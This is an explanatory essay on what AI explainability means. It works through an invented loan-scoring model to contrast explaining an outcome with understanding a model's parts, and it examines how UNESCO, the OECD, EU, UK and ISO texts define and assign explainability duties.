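# What AI explainability means: making outcomes intelligible versus understanding the parts

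## The two meanings of explainability, shown on one loan decision

Explainability, in artificial intelligence (AI), is the extent to which people can understand how an AI system works or why it produced a particular result. MYCIN, a research program from the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, used rules that its programmers had written by hand, and a doctor could look up the rules that had contributed to a diagnosis. Most current systems learn from data instead, and can contain millions of numbers. Engineers and lawyers call a system a black box when people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow what happens in between. Banks, employers and hospitals use such systems in decisions about individuals, and lawmakers have responded with rules that require explanations.

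Those rules, and the scholarly definitions around them, use one word for two ideas. Sometimes explainability means that a person can follow how and why a system, taken as a whole decision process, reached a given outcome. The name for this here is process-level intelligibility. At other times it means that someone understands the inputs, the outputs, what each part of the algorithm does and how it contributes to the outcome, which is component understandability. UNESCO's definition contains both. Other definitions are loose enough to fit either: *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), which compares existing definitions, arrives at a system's ability to provide information that helps a human understand it, and a person can understand a system in both of these ways. (The neighbouring word "interpretability" is little help, since some authors use it for the workings and others for the meaning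 of the result.)

A single refused loan is enough to show the difference.

### The model and the people around it

Suppose a software firm builds a system that predicts whether people will repay a loan, and a bank uses it to decide on applications. The firm is the developer, the organisation that builds or trains the system. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own activity. The applicant is the affected person, the individual the bank decides about. The case is invented and much simpler than real credit scoring, but anyone can check it with a calculator.

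At the centre is a model: a formula that turns facts about a person into a prediction. The facts are its inputs, and here there are three, namely yearly income in thousands, the number of missed payments on earlier debts, and years of credit history. Each input has a weight, a fixed number that sets how strongly the input counts and in which direction. The formula multiplies each input by its weight and adds a constant, which gives a score, s:

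s = −2 + 0.05 × income − 0.8 × missed payments + 0.3 × years of history

The score can be any number, so a further step squeezes it into a probability of repayment between 0 and 1:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

where e is about 2.718. A score of exactly 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and higher scores give higher probabilities. The bank approves the loan if the probability is 0.5 or more. That cut-off is the threshold.

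The software firm gathered records of past loans and their outcomes, then ran a procedure, called training, that adjusted the constant and the weights until the predictions fitted the outcomes as closely as possible. Nobody at the firm picked the weights, but the bank did choose the threshold, based on how much risk it was willing to take. Another bank could buy the same model and choose 0.4.

### The component account

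The applicant has an income of 30, two missed payments and one year of credit history. An account of the parts lists how each of these affects the score.

| Part | Applicant's value | Weight | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | – | – | −2.0 |
| Income (thousands) | 30 | 0.05 | +1.5 |
| Missed payments | 2 | −0.8 | −1.6 |
| Years of history | 1 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| Score | | | −1.8 |

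A score of −1.8 gives a probability of about 0.14. That is below 0.5, so the bank refuses.

Nothing between input and output is missing here, and the same few lines cover every other applicant too. An auditor who has them can work out that one missed payment costs as much as 16,000 of yearly income brings in, and can ask whether that is a sensible rate of exchange. The auditor can also see that age and postcode do not appear in the formula. (Whether income or length of history partly stands in for age is a further question, and the formula alone will not settle it.)

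Logistic regressions like this one are among the most readable credit models. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, counts them among the models that a person with some training in machine learning can in principle understand, and contrasts them with modern neural networks, whose many layers of calculation are hard for anyone to follow. A developer can print out every weight in such a network and still be unable to give an account of its parts as plain as the one in the table. The term "black box" is therefore used both for a network that may be opaque even to the engineers who trained it and for a formula like the one above, which is opaque to the bank only if the software firm keeps it secret.

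### The process account

Now take the letter that the bank might send:

> We have refused your application. An automated model estimated your chance of repaying at about 14 per cent, and we require at least 50 per cent. The main reasons were your two missed payments and your short credit history. You would have qualified with no missed payments and two years of credit history. A loan officer reviewed the result before we made the decision.

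This explanation gives the applicant the main reasons for the decision, a change that would have altered the result, the bank's threshold and the part a person played. It includes no weights or formula. Researchers have developed methods for producing the reasons and the change, but both methods have complications even in a model this small.

The sentence about what would have changed the result is a counterfactual explanation. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) traces the idea of explaining a system's decisions in this way to a 2014 article by Martens and Provost. The version used here comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, whose own example is a bank that turns down an applicant with an income of £30,000 and adds that £45,000 would have been enough. In their definition, such an explanation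 names the values that certain variables had, and then other values for those variables that would have produced a different score, with everything else held constant. Ideally the change is as small as possible. Several changes will usually do, as they do here:

| What changes | Score | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.8 | 0.14 | Refusal |
| No missed payments | −0.2 | 0.45 | Refusal |
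| No missed payments, two years of history | 0.1 | 0.52 | Approval |
| No missed payments, income of 34 | 0 | 0.50 | Approval |
| Income of 66 | 0 | 0.50 | Approval |
| Seven years of history | 0 | 0.50 | Approval |

The missed payments in the second row lower the applicant's score more than anything else about her, but she would not have got the loan even without them. A letter that said only that they were the main reason would be accurate, but she would probably conclude, wrongly, that a clean record would have got her the loan.

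The remaining rows raise another difficulty, which *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) sets out. A counterfactual names a change that is sufficient but not necessary for a different result, and the most useful one names the change the applicant would find easiest to make. The bank does not know which change that is. This applicant cannot undo two missed payments. She might find it easier to earn more than to wait six years, or the reverse. Wachter and colleagues saw this problem and suggested giving people several different counterfactuals instead of only the closest one.

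The bank can find these alternatives without the formula, by entering altered versions of the application and noting the results. *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018) explicitly treats the model as a black box throughout. Unlike most other events, a computer decision can be rerun with a single fact changed. This fits the observation in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that the causes of a system's decisions are easier to understand than the causes of natural phenomena.

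### Why the "main reason" can move

The letter also lists the main reasons for the decision, which usually come from feature attribution, a method that gives each input a number for its share in one result. The best-known version is SHAP. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) explains that SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and divides the difference between that average and the individual's prediction among the inputs. The loan score is additive, meaning that it sums a separate term for each input, so each input's share depends on that input alone.

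Even so, someone has to decide whose average to use. Suppose the bank compares the applicant with its customers in general, and their averages (also invented) are an income of 40, half a missed payment and six years of history. Their average score is 1.4, so she is 3.2 below them. The main reason for the refusal is then her short history, which accounts for 1.5 of that gap, while the missed payments account for 1.2 and her income for 0.5.

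She can also be compared with people who have only recently begun to borrow, who average an income of 28, half a missed payment and two years of history. Their score is −0.4, which is 1.4 above hers. Her missed payments now account for 1.2 of that gap and her shorter history for 0.3, while her slightly higher income reduces it by 0.1, so the main reason is the missed payments. The table in the component account also relies on a comparison, with an imaginary person who has no income, no debts and no history, which is why her one year of history counts in her favour there.

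*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes the same effect in a more complicated type of credit model. The leading factor behind an applicant's poor score changes with the credit profiles the analyst uses for comparison, even though the applicant's record and the model stay the same. None of the resulting lists of factors is false, so a law that requires a bank to state the main reason but doesn't specify the comparison profiles leaves the bank some room to choose which reason to give.

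Also, only the score divides cleanly among the inputs, not the probability. Clearing two missed payments adds 1.6 to any applicant's score. It raises this applicant's probability by 0.31, from 0.14 to 0.45, but would raise the probability of someone already at 0.88 by only about 0.09. When a model's inputs interact, one input's share can depend on all the others, and Günther and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect real models to be additive.

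### What each account leaves out

An applicant who has the formula could in principle work out her own counterfactuals, but most people would not manage it in practice. Górski argues that formulas and weights are no use to a consumer unless somebody connects them to her situation, and that even source code or training data would not give her anything to act on. The formula also leaves out facts about the decision, such as where the bank got the figure of two missed payments, whether that figure is right, whether the loan officer could have overruled the model or only signed off on its result, and why the threshold was 0.5. At a bank with the same weights but a threshold of 0.4, a clean payment record would have been enough to get the loan.

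The letter also covers only one person on one day, so an applicant who wants to act on it has to guess how the model behaves in other cases. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old with an account balance of $4,000 who learns that $14,000 would have got her the loan. She starts saving, assuming that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that the advice will still hold when she is 34. In a complicated model either assumption can be false, and she couldn't tell from the explanation. Both kinds of assumption are safe in the loan model here, because the weights on income and history are positive for everyone, so extra income or history never hurts. But the letter doesn't include this fact about the model's parts.

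Wachter and colleagues say an explanation should help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change next time. They argue that none of these aims requires explaining the system's internal logic. The letter does reasonably well at helping the applicant understand the decision and plan for next time, but their claim looks too strong when it comes to contesting the decision, at least in this case. The applicant can dispute the record if she never missed those payments. But she cannot use the letter to argue that 0.8 is an unreasonable penalty for a missed payment, because she does not know that the number exists.

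### Who holds the information

The software firm has the training data and the weights, and knows how it arrived at them. The bank has the application, the threshold and the record of any human review. Only the applicant knows which changes she could manage. Each party may know little beyond its own share. Górski notes that when several organisations divide the development and use of a model, technical problems, poor communication or trade secrecy may keep each from learning how the rest works.

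British figures suggest that this is common. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents a survey that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms. It drew responses from 196 firms, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), and outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems those firms reported. Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) reports that 77% of respondents said they had deep knowledge of the systems they had built themselves, but only 24% said so of third-party systems, and 81% relied on vendor assurances and contracts. These are the firms' own assessments and cover all kinds of AI, including coding assistants, so they do not measure how well banks understand credit models in particular. Still, a bank that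 buys its model can easily be able to write the letter but not produce the table.

The choice of definition therefore determines which organisation must disclose what, and to whom. If explainability means component understandability, the duty falls most naturally on the software firm, and the likely readers are the bank, an auditor or a regulator. If it means process-level intelligibility, the bank owes the applicant a letter, and the software firm may owe nobody anything beyond a working system that the bank can query. The EU's AI Act treats these two relationships separately. As Günther and colleagues explain, Article 13 covers what the developer must give the deployer so that the deployer can interpret the system's output, and Article 86 covers what the deployer must explain to the person affected.

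## UNESCO's definition, clause by clause

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, included both meanings of explainability in paragraph 40 of its *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence*, which its member states adopted on 23 November 2021. The same paragraph covers the developer's duty and the deployer's duty, which the EU put in separate articles.

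UNESCO first defines explainability as "making intelligible and providing insight into the outcome of AI systems". In the second sentence, the term "also refers to" the understandability of the input, the output and "the functioning of each algorithmic building block", and of that block's contribution to the outcome. The third sentence, which begins with "Thus", connects these ideas to transparency, and the last two cover duties.

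| Sentence | What people should understand | Who should understand it | How well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The outcome of the system | Nobody named | "Intelligible", with "insight" |
| Building blocks | Input, output, the functioning of each block and its contribution | Nobody named | "Understandability" |
| "Thus" | Outcomes and the sub-processes behind them | Nobody named | "Should aim to be understandable and traceable", as suits the context |
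| Duty on algorithms | The algorithms developed | Nobody named | "Explainable" |
| Duty on decisions | The decision behind an action | The "end user", by implication | "Meaningful" |

### The outcome

Elsewhere in the Recommendation, UNESCO gives prediction and decision-making as examples of outcomes, so in the loan case "outcome" covers both the 14 per cent probability and the refusal. These need different explanations. The probability comes from the formula alone, but the refusal also depends on the threshold, the one number the bank chose itself. With a threshold of 0.1, the same applicant would have got her loan. A bank that explained only the probability could claim to have made "the outcome" intelligible without explaining the threshold.

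The sentence less clearly covers the loan officer who reviewed the result, because it refers to the outcome "of AI systems" and she is not part of one. Process-level intelligibility, which covers the whole decision process, is therefore a slightly generous reading of these words. The duty on decisions supports it better, because there UNESCO asks for an explanation of whatever decision led to "the action taken", and the loan officer had a part in that decision.

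Paragraph 40 doesn't specify who an outcome should be intelligible to, and the applicant, the loan officer and a banking supervisor would each want to know different things. UNESCO does mention audiences elsewhere, saying in paragraph 39 that transparency provides suitable information to "the respective addressees" and telling states in paragraph 70 to consider the target audience when they set requirements. It probably left the audience in paragraph 40 for others to specify.

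The standard an explanation must meet is a little clearer. "Intelligible" implies success, since an explanation that nobody can follow makes nothing intelligible. "Insight" is a weaker requirement, and a single true fact, such as the two missed payments, might satisfy it even though that fact alone would mislead the applicant. UNESCO joins the two terms with "and", so a bank that provides only insight should not meet the standard.

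### The building blocks

The sentence on parts is demanding because it requires an account of "each" building block. An account of the loan model that covered income and missed payments but omitted the length of credit history would fail. A complete account is easy for the loan model because it has so few parts. But UNESCO doesn't define how large a building block is, and the work required varies enormously depending on whether it is a single weight or a whole model.

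It is also unclear whose input and output UNESCO means. In UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), the phrase was "the input, output and behaviour of each algorithmic building block", which most naturally means that each block has its own input and output. The adopted text has an extra "the" before "functioning", so a reader can now take the input and output to be those of the whole system. In the loan model, the system's input is three facts about the applicant and its output is a refusal, but the blocks also have outputs, such as the −1.6 for missed payments and the score of −1.8. The extra word may well be an accident of style, but it could save a developer a lot of work, because these in-between values are a large part of what people find hard to understand in a network with many layers.

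"Understandability" is a property of the system and doesn't require that anyone has understood it. A software firm could meet this standard with documentation that nobody reads. Whether the loan model passes depends on who must be able to understand it, which the definition again doesn't specify. An auditor with some training could understand every part of the model, but most applicants could not.

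Marie Anne Cyra H. Uy, an international lawyer, divided the definition into much the same two halves six days before its adoption. In *The Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in International Law*, published on executiveeducation.blog, she reads the sentence on outcomes as describing a process that calls for action by "relevant actors", and the sentence on parts as describing a quality that developers should build into their product. She compares the parts to the input-process-output model, a basic systems design tool that charts what goes into a system, what happens to it there and what comes out. She considers this a crucial bridge between law and computer science because it narrows what experts from both fields have to examine.

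The comparison works for most of the sentence, but it leaves out each block's contribution to the outcome, which is separate from how the block functions. In the loan model, the history block multiplies years by 0.3 and does nothing else. Its contribution to the applicant's score can be +0.3 or −1.5, depending on whom the analyst compares her with, and UNESCO doesn't specify a baseline.

UNESCO's wording leaves open whether a system must meet both descriptions to count as explainable, because "also refers to" could introduce another requirement or only another use of the word. If it is only another use, the software firm could call its algorithm explainable because the bank can write good letters with it, without ever accounting for the parts. But in the "Thus" sentence, UNESCO sets the same aim for outcomes and for the sub-processes that lead to them. Reading both descriptions as required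 therefore seems better, though the wording doesn't force it.

### Whether the "Thus" follows

UNESCO concludes that explainability is "closely related to transparency". Testing that claim requires knowing what transparency is, but the adopted text does not strictly define it. In the May 2020 version, transparency "means" allowing people to understand how others research, design, develop, deploy and use AI systems. Paragraph 39 of the adopted text describes only what transparency "aims at", "can enable" and "may include".

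Transparency may include insight into the factors that affect a particular prediction or decision. This is nearly the same as paragraph 40's sentence about outcomes, so the conclusion holds for outcomes almost by definition. A letter that tells an applicant why she was refused is an example of both transparency and explainability.

The connection is looser for the building blocks. Transparency about parts means access to them, which the software firm gives by handing over its formula, weights or code. Access is nearly all an auditor needs to understand the loan model, but it is not enough for understanding the parts of a large neural network. Nor is it necessary for understanding an outcome, since the bank can send an intelligible letter while the firm keeps its weights secret. UNESCO's conclusion holds only because "closely related" is a weak claim. People need some information about a system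 to understand it, as they do with anything else.

UNESCO's reason is also odd. UNESCO says that outcomes and sub-processes "should aim to be understandable and traceable", which is about how systems ought to be, not how two concepts relate. The word "traceable" first appears in the paragraph here. Tracing requires records, such as which version of the model produced a refusal and from which data, and a bank can keep perfect records of a system that nobody understands. Traceability fits better with transparency, and UNESCO pairs it with auditability in paragraph 43. Much of the connection between the two concepts comes from adding "traceable".

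UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), a background paper of 10 April for the expert group that wrote the first version, noted that transparency and explainability were often confused. An annex listed the principles that COMEST, UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology, had proposed in 2019. COMEST distinguished explainability, which meant that an AI was "able to provide insight into its functioning", from transparency, which concerned the data used in training. Five weeks later, the experts had kept the word "insight" but applied it to the outcome rather than the AI's functioning. The same annex contained the OECD's principle, which centres on whether the people affected can understand an outcome. Paragraph 40's two meanings may come from these two entries, but neither of the 2020 drafts includes an explanation of where the wording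 came from.

### What changed between 2020 and 2021

Twenty-four independent experts wrote the first version, dated 15 May 2020. A public consultation that summer brought in more than 50,000 comments, and the experts revised their text into UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), dated 7 September. Governments then negotiated the text, finishing on 25 June 2021 with UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Paragraph 40 of that draft differs from the adopted version by one comma.

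| Point | 15 May 2020 | 7 September 2020 | 25 June 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building blocks belong to | AI models | AI systems | AI systems |
| What to understand about a block | Behaviour | Behaviour | Functioning |
| Outcomes and sub-processes | "Should be" understandable | "Should be" understandable | "Should aim to be" understandable |
| Duties in the definition paragraph | None | None | Explainable algorithms; explanations with decisions |
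| Sharing code or datasets | Not usually part of transparency | Transparency may require it if people foresee serious harm to human rights | Transparency may require it if there are serious threats to human rights |

The change from "models" to "systems" and the reversal on code therefore date from the experts' revision in the summer of 2020. The other changes came in the following nine months and are hard to date more exactly, because they could have been made at any of several stages. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), 48 member states and two observers sent written comments, which UNESCO's staff incorporated in January and February 2021. An intermediate draft went to governments in March, according to UNESCO's *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation on the Ethics* (2021). Between the two formal sessions, negotiators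 then spent more than 40 hours on text that included paragraph 40.

The first version was tidier in one respect, because its sentence on outcomes was about "systems" and its sentence on parts was about "models". This matched the difference between a whole decision process and the formula at its centre. With "systems" in both sentences, people should also understand how the other algorithmic parts of the system work. For the bank, those parts include the rule that turns a probability into an approval or a refusal, but not the loan officer.

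"Functioning" looks like a tougher standard than "behaviour". A block's behaviour is what comes out for a given input, which anyone who can run the block can test. Its functioning suggests how it turns the input into the output. There is no difference for a block that multiplies income by 0.05, but a researcher could chart the behaviour of a neural network layer thoroughly and have little idea how it works. Still, a single word is weak evidence of a tougher standard. The same substitution occurs in paragraph 52, on the monitoring of algorithms, so the editors may just have preferred "functioning" throughout. The rapporteur's summary of the debate on transparency and explainability does not mention the change.

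Adding "aim to" clearly weakens the text. A developer whose system nobody could understand had fallen short under the 2020 wording, but under the adopted wording it can reply that it tried. "Should" and a qualification about context had already softened the sentence. In the same nine months, however, the paragraph gained its two duties. The 2020 drafts of the paragraph described explainability without saying that anyone should provide it.

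Within four months, the experts moved from a default against sharing code towards a default of sharing it. The governments kept the new position, which UNESCO's rapporteur notes they thought important. Singapore objected that the sentence did not identify who should receive the code or datasets, and that such a general requirement might infringe privacy and intellectual property and weaken cybersecurity. Singapore had a point, because code could be essential to an auditor or a regulator but, as Górski argues, is no use to most refused applicants. The sentence would be safer and more useful if it named auditors and regulators as the recipients. It appears in paragraph 39, on transparency, so UNESCO never makes sharing code a condition of explainability.

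### Who owes what

UNESCO wants AI actors to "commit to ensuring that the algorithms developed are explainable". In the loan case, only the software firm developed an algorithm, so this duty fits the developer. The bank could act on it indirectly, by refusing to buy a model the firm cannot explain. The duty to give a meaningful explanation with a decision fits the deployer, because the bank makes the decision and writes to the applicant.

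But UNESCO assigns neither duty in this way. The duty on algorithms falls on "AI actors" collectively. For the duty on decisions, UNESCO writes only that "it should be ensured", without saying by whom, and the nearest candidates are the same AI actors. The Recommendation defines these as anyone involved in at least one stage of a system's life cycle, which runs from research to termination and includes trade and financing. The definition therefore covers the firm's investors, as well as end-users, whom UNESCO lists by name.

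Paragraph 40 also makes the end user the person who should get the explanation, so on a literal reading end users are among those who must explain the outcome to end users. The bank's staff use the credit model, not the loan applicant, so a strict reading would also protect the loan officer instead of the applicant. UNESCO can hardly have intended that. Paragraph 38 refers to individuals whose rights and freedoms a decision affects, whether or not they use the system, and it makes sense to read "end user" the same way.

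Another weakness in the duty on decisions is its unclear exception for effects on the end user that are "temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low risk". If meeting any one of these conditions exempts the bank, it could argue that a refusal is easily reversible because the applicant can apply again next year or try a competitor. But "otherwise" suggests that temporary and easily reversible effects are only examples of low risk. On that reading, the bank would have to show that the refusal did her little harm. This reading protects applicants more and is probably the more natural one.

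Paragraph 38 is more practical. It says organisations should tell people when an algorithm has informed or made a decision, and people should then be able to request explanatory information from "the relevant AI actor" or a public institution. They should also be able to see the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and freedoms, and to put their case to a designated member of staff who can review and correct it. Normally only the organisation that made a decision can correct it, so this describes the deployer without using the word. The "relevant" actor for an information request depends on the question. The bank can tell the applicant why the threshold is 0.5, but the applicant would have to ask the software firm why a missed payment subtracts 0.8.

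In September 2020 the experts had written that people "have the right to be aware" of such decisions. Some governments wanted to keep to the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the negotiators agreed to stop calling access to information and notice of algorithmic processing rights. The final version describes in more detail what an applicant should be able to do, but doesn't call any of it a right.

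Three other paragraphs bear on who should explain what. Paragraph 41 only relates transparency and explainability to "adequate responsibility and accountability measures". Paragraph 42 is more useful because it says that ethical responsibility and liability for decisions based on an AI system should rest with AI actors "corresponding to their role in the life cycle". Neither 2020 draft contains the words about roles. They support making developers explain the algorithms and deployers explain the decisions, although they concern who is responsible for a decision rather than who must explain it. Under paragraph 35, governments should make sure that responsibility for any stage of the life cycle can always be attributed to a person or an existing legal entity.

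The most serious gap is that none of these paragraphs requires the software firm to tell the bank what the bank needs to know. A bank that doesn't understand the model it bought could accept its duty to the applicant in good faith and be unable to carry it out.

### From a voluntary text to national rules

The Recommendation is not binding, so a bank cannot break the law by ignoring paragraph 40. Its opening provisions invite member states to apply it "on a voluntary basis", a phrase missing from both 2020 drafts. A UNESCO recommendation needs no ratification, and states report on what they have done about it, generally every four years. Global Partners Digital, a digital-rights organisation, recalls in *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021) that many states insisted during the negotiations that the instrument was entirely voluntary. It still expected the text to have considerable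 normative value. The voluntary status may have made a requirement as strict as "each algorithmic building block" easier for governments to accept. The large majority also cited the text's non-binding status when they refused a request from Russia and Iran to mention domestic legislation in the paragraph on open data, adding that each country's laws would apply anyway.

There is also little older law to fill the gaps in the definition. Uy points out that explainability, unlike proportionality, had no established place in international law when UNESCO took it up.

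Any binding force has to come from national rules, which paragraph 70 asks states to write. These rules should set clear requirements for transparency and explainability that take into account the field of application, the intended use, the target audience and what is feasible. Paragraph 40 leaves most of these factors unspecified. Including feasibility gives states considerable discretion. A government could decide that nobody can account for every part of a large neural network, require only reasons for outcomes, and still say that it had followed the Recommendation.

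UNESCO also promised a readiness assessment, which helps a state work out how prepared it is to apply the Recommendation, and a method for ethical impact assessment, which examines the likely effects of AI systems. Russia wanted both to be available only on request, and the final text offers them to "interested" states. Under paragraph 53, an impact assessment should establish oversight mechanisms, including explainability, so that reviewers can assess algorithms, data and design processes. That is much closer to component understandability, this time with a specified audience of reviewers, some of them external. If a government relied on impact assessments alone, auditors could be well informed while applicants still had no idea why a bank had turned them down.

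Using either tool doesn't prove that a state has applied paragraph 40. A country can complete a readiness assessment without any bank changing the letters it sends to applicants. The four-year interval puts the first national reports at around the end of 2025. They can be checked for a rule that settles what UNESCO left open, namely whether the applicant gets reasons or an auditor gets information about the system's parts, and which company has to supply them. Copying paragraph 40 word for word into national guidelines would not settle these questions.

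## Definitions centred on the person affected

UNESCO never specified who should find an outcome intelligible, but the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had done so more than two years earlier. The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, an online commentary on one of its AI principles, defines explainability as enabling the people affected by an outcome to understand how it "was arrived at".

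This official definition is almost purely about process-level intelligibility. It requires that a particular person be able to follow how a particular result came about. In the loan case, the applicant should be able to follow how her three figures produced a score and how the bank's threshold turned that score into a refusal. A general description of how the bank scores people would not be enough, nor would a printout of the weights that she could not connect with her own case. The definition does not require anyone at the bank or the software firm to understand every part of the model.

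### The principle in 2019 and in 2024

Principle 1.3 belongs to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the first intergovernmental standard on AI, which ministers adopted on 22 May 2019 and revised on 3 May 2024. The word "explainability" occurs only in the principle's heading, so the definition comes entirely from the commentary. The principle lists purposes for which AI actors should provide "meaningful information". The revision changed all of these purposes except making people aware that they are dealing with an AI system.

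| Purpose | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General understanding | Of AI systems | Of AI systems, including their capabilities and limitations |
| Understanding a result | Those affected can understand the outcome | Those affected can understand the output, from plain information on the sources of data or input, factors, processes "and/or" logic, "where feasible and useful" |
| Challenging a result | Those adversely affected can challenge the outcome, based on plain information about the factors and the logic behind it | Those adversely affected get information that enables them to challenge the output |

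The revision changed who the information is for and when it can be left out, as well as clarifying what AI actors should provide, which is how the OECD describes it. In 2019 the plain information about factors and logic was tied to the right to challenge an outcome, so it was for people adversely affected. Now it is for everyone affected, and it can include where the data came from, which would help an applicant who doubts that she ever missed two payments. But the bank can now leave the information out if providing it isn't feasible or useful, and the wording "and/or" lets it give the factors without the logic.

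The clause on challenges no longer describes the information to be provided, but it still calls for that information, with no exception for feasibility. On a strict reading, a bank that finds it too hard to explain a refusal still owes the applicant whatever information she needs to dispute it. That seems the better reading, although a bank could reply that the clause no longer specifies what that information is.

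Like UNESCO's wording, the change from "outcome" to "output" could help a bank that wanted to explain only the probability and not the threshold. The OECD probably didn't intend this, since its definition of an AI system counts decisions as well as predictions as outputs, and the commentary still uses "outcome". In the same revision, the OECD moved its text on traceability to the principle on accountability. It therefore treats keeping records and making a result understandable as separate tasks, whereas UNESCO combines them in one sentence.

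### What the OECD accepts as an explanation

In the commentary, the OECD lists what AI actors "may consider providing", in clear and simple terms. An explanation may give the main factors or the determinant factors. It may also give the data, logic or algorithm that produced the specific result, or the reason a similar-looking case ended differently.

The OECD doesn't explain how a main factor differs from a determinant one. A sensible reading is that a main factor accounts for a large share of the result, and a determinant factor is one that could have reversed it. In the loan model, these are different inputs. When the applicant is compared with the bank's customers in general, her income accounts for the smallest part of her shortfall, and her missed payments account for more than twice as much. Yet an income of 66,000 would have got her the loan with nothing else changed, while clearing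 the missed payments would not have been enough. So income is a determinant factor but not a main one, and the missed payments are a main factor but not a determinant one. If the bank may give her either list, it can choose whether she worries about her income or her missed payments.

An explanation of similar cases would instead show the effect of the threshold the bank chose. Suppose two people have no missed payments and one year of history, but one earns 34,000 and the other 33,000. Their probabilities are 0.50 and 0.49, and only one of them gets a loan. The threshold explains this difference in treatment, while their records hardly do.

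The OECD's list also includes the algorithm, so a bank could meet the definition by sending the component account from the loan example. But the list uses "or", and "may consider" makes every item optional. So the definition allows an explanation of the parts as one way to make the outcome understood, but doesn't require it.

### Source code and the cost in accuracy

The OECD does not generally expect anyone to disclose source code, other proprietary code or proprietary datasets. According to its commentary, this is because they may be too technically complex to help people understand an outcome, and because they may be intellectual property, including trade secrets.

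The point about complexity holds for most refused applicants, but not for a model as small as the loan formula, which fits on one line. The only argument left in that case is trade secrecy, which concerns the software firm's interests and has nothing to do with what people can understand. Unlike UNESCO, the OECD makes no exception for serious threats to human rights.

The OECD also warns that requiring explainability can make some systems less accurate, because developers may have to reduce the variables to a set small enough for humans to understand, which could be a poor choice for complicated problems. But this loss of accuracy comes from simplifying the model, which the OECD's own definition doesn't require. A bank can find out which changes would have reversed a refusal by rerunning the application with different details, and this doesn't affect the model's accuracy. The warning would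 be a stronger objection to a definition that required an understanding of the parts. It would also matter if rerunning a very complicated model gave unreliable explanations, but whether it does is an empirical question.

Its other warnings, about privacy, security and expense, apply more directly. If the bank explains a refusal by comparing the applicant with a similar customer, it may reveal something about that customer. The costs could fall disproportionately on small companies.

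### Definitions from the EU, the UK and ISO

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, presented its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. For the group, explainability means being able to explain both the technical processes of an AI system and the related human decisions, such as the choice of where to use it.

The human half of this definition improves on the OECD's wording because a refusal depends on the bank's decisions to use the model and to set the threshold at 0.5, which are not facts about the AI system. The technical half is ambiguous because "technical processes" could mean the steps that led to one refusal or the model's workings in general. The group's definition therefore allows for component understandability more than the OECD's does.

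The group also had a broader principle called explicability. Under this principle, as quoted in AI4Media's *Ethics and Trustworthy AI Initiatives*, processes should be transparent, people should communicate a system's capabilities and purpose openly, and decisions should be explainable, as far as possible, "to those directly and indirectly affected". Where a black box makes an explanation impossible, AI4Media notes, the group falls back on traceability, auditability and open communication about what the system can do. An applicant who gets only these still doesn't know why the bank refused her.

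The guidelines are still voluntary. In July 2020, the expert group turned them into a self-assessment checklist, which the European Commission describes as a tool for developers and deployers. The EU has since passed binding rules in the AI Act.

The British government's 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, defines explainability as the extent to which relevant parties can access, interpret and understand an AI system's decision-making processes. The word "access" suggests inspection, because someone who reads a summary of a process may not have had access to the process itself. It therefore suits a regulator better than a borrower. The government left existing regulators to apply the idea in their own fields, and kept this arrangement in its February 2024 response to the consultation.

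Engineers have their own definition in ISO/IEC 22989, an international technical standard for AI terms. According to *Explainability of artificial intelligence systems*, from the French telecoms company Orange, the standard defines explainability as a system's property of expressing the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. For the loan, those factors are the two missed payments and the short history. The bank's threshold and the loan officer are hard to fit into this definition, because they aren't obviously factors that influence the system's result.

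ISO/IEC (2022) defines an "AI component" as a functional element from which an AI system is built, but the same standard's definition of explainability doesn't use the term. Orange suggests extending that definition to cover the system's behaviour beyond its results, which would bring it closer to the second half of UNESCO's definition.

A newer technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), supplements the standard without replacing it. It describes methods for meeting the explainability objectives of an open list of stakeholders that includes academia, industry, policy makers and end users. A loan applicant is not strictly an end user here, just as under UNESCO's paragraph 40.

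| Text | What people should understand | Who should understand it | Who should explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principle and commentary | How an outcome came about | People the outcome affects | AI actors, according to their roles |
| EU expert group | Technical processes and related human decisions | Each stakeholder, at a suitable level | Developers and deployers |
| UK white paper | Decision-making processes | Relevant parties | Whoever the regulator for the field decides |
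| ISO/IEC 22989 | Important factors behind the results | Humans | Nobody named, since explainability is a property of the system |

### Two meanings of "process"

"Process" is ambiguous in several of these texts. It can mean how the system produced one result, as in process-level intelligibility, or how people designed, tested and supervised the system. British guidance has separate terms for explanations of each, but those terms conflict with the vocabulary used so far.

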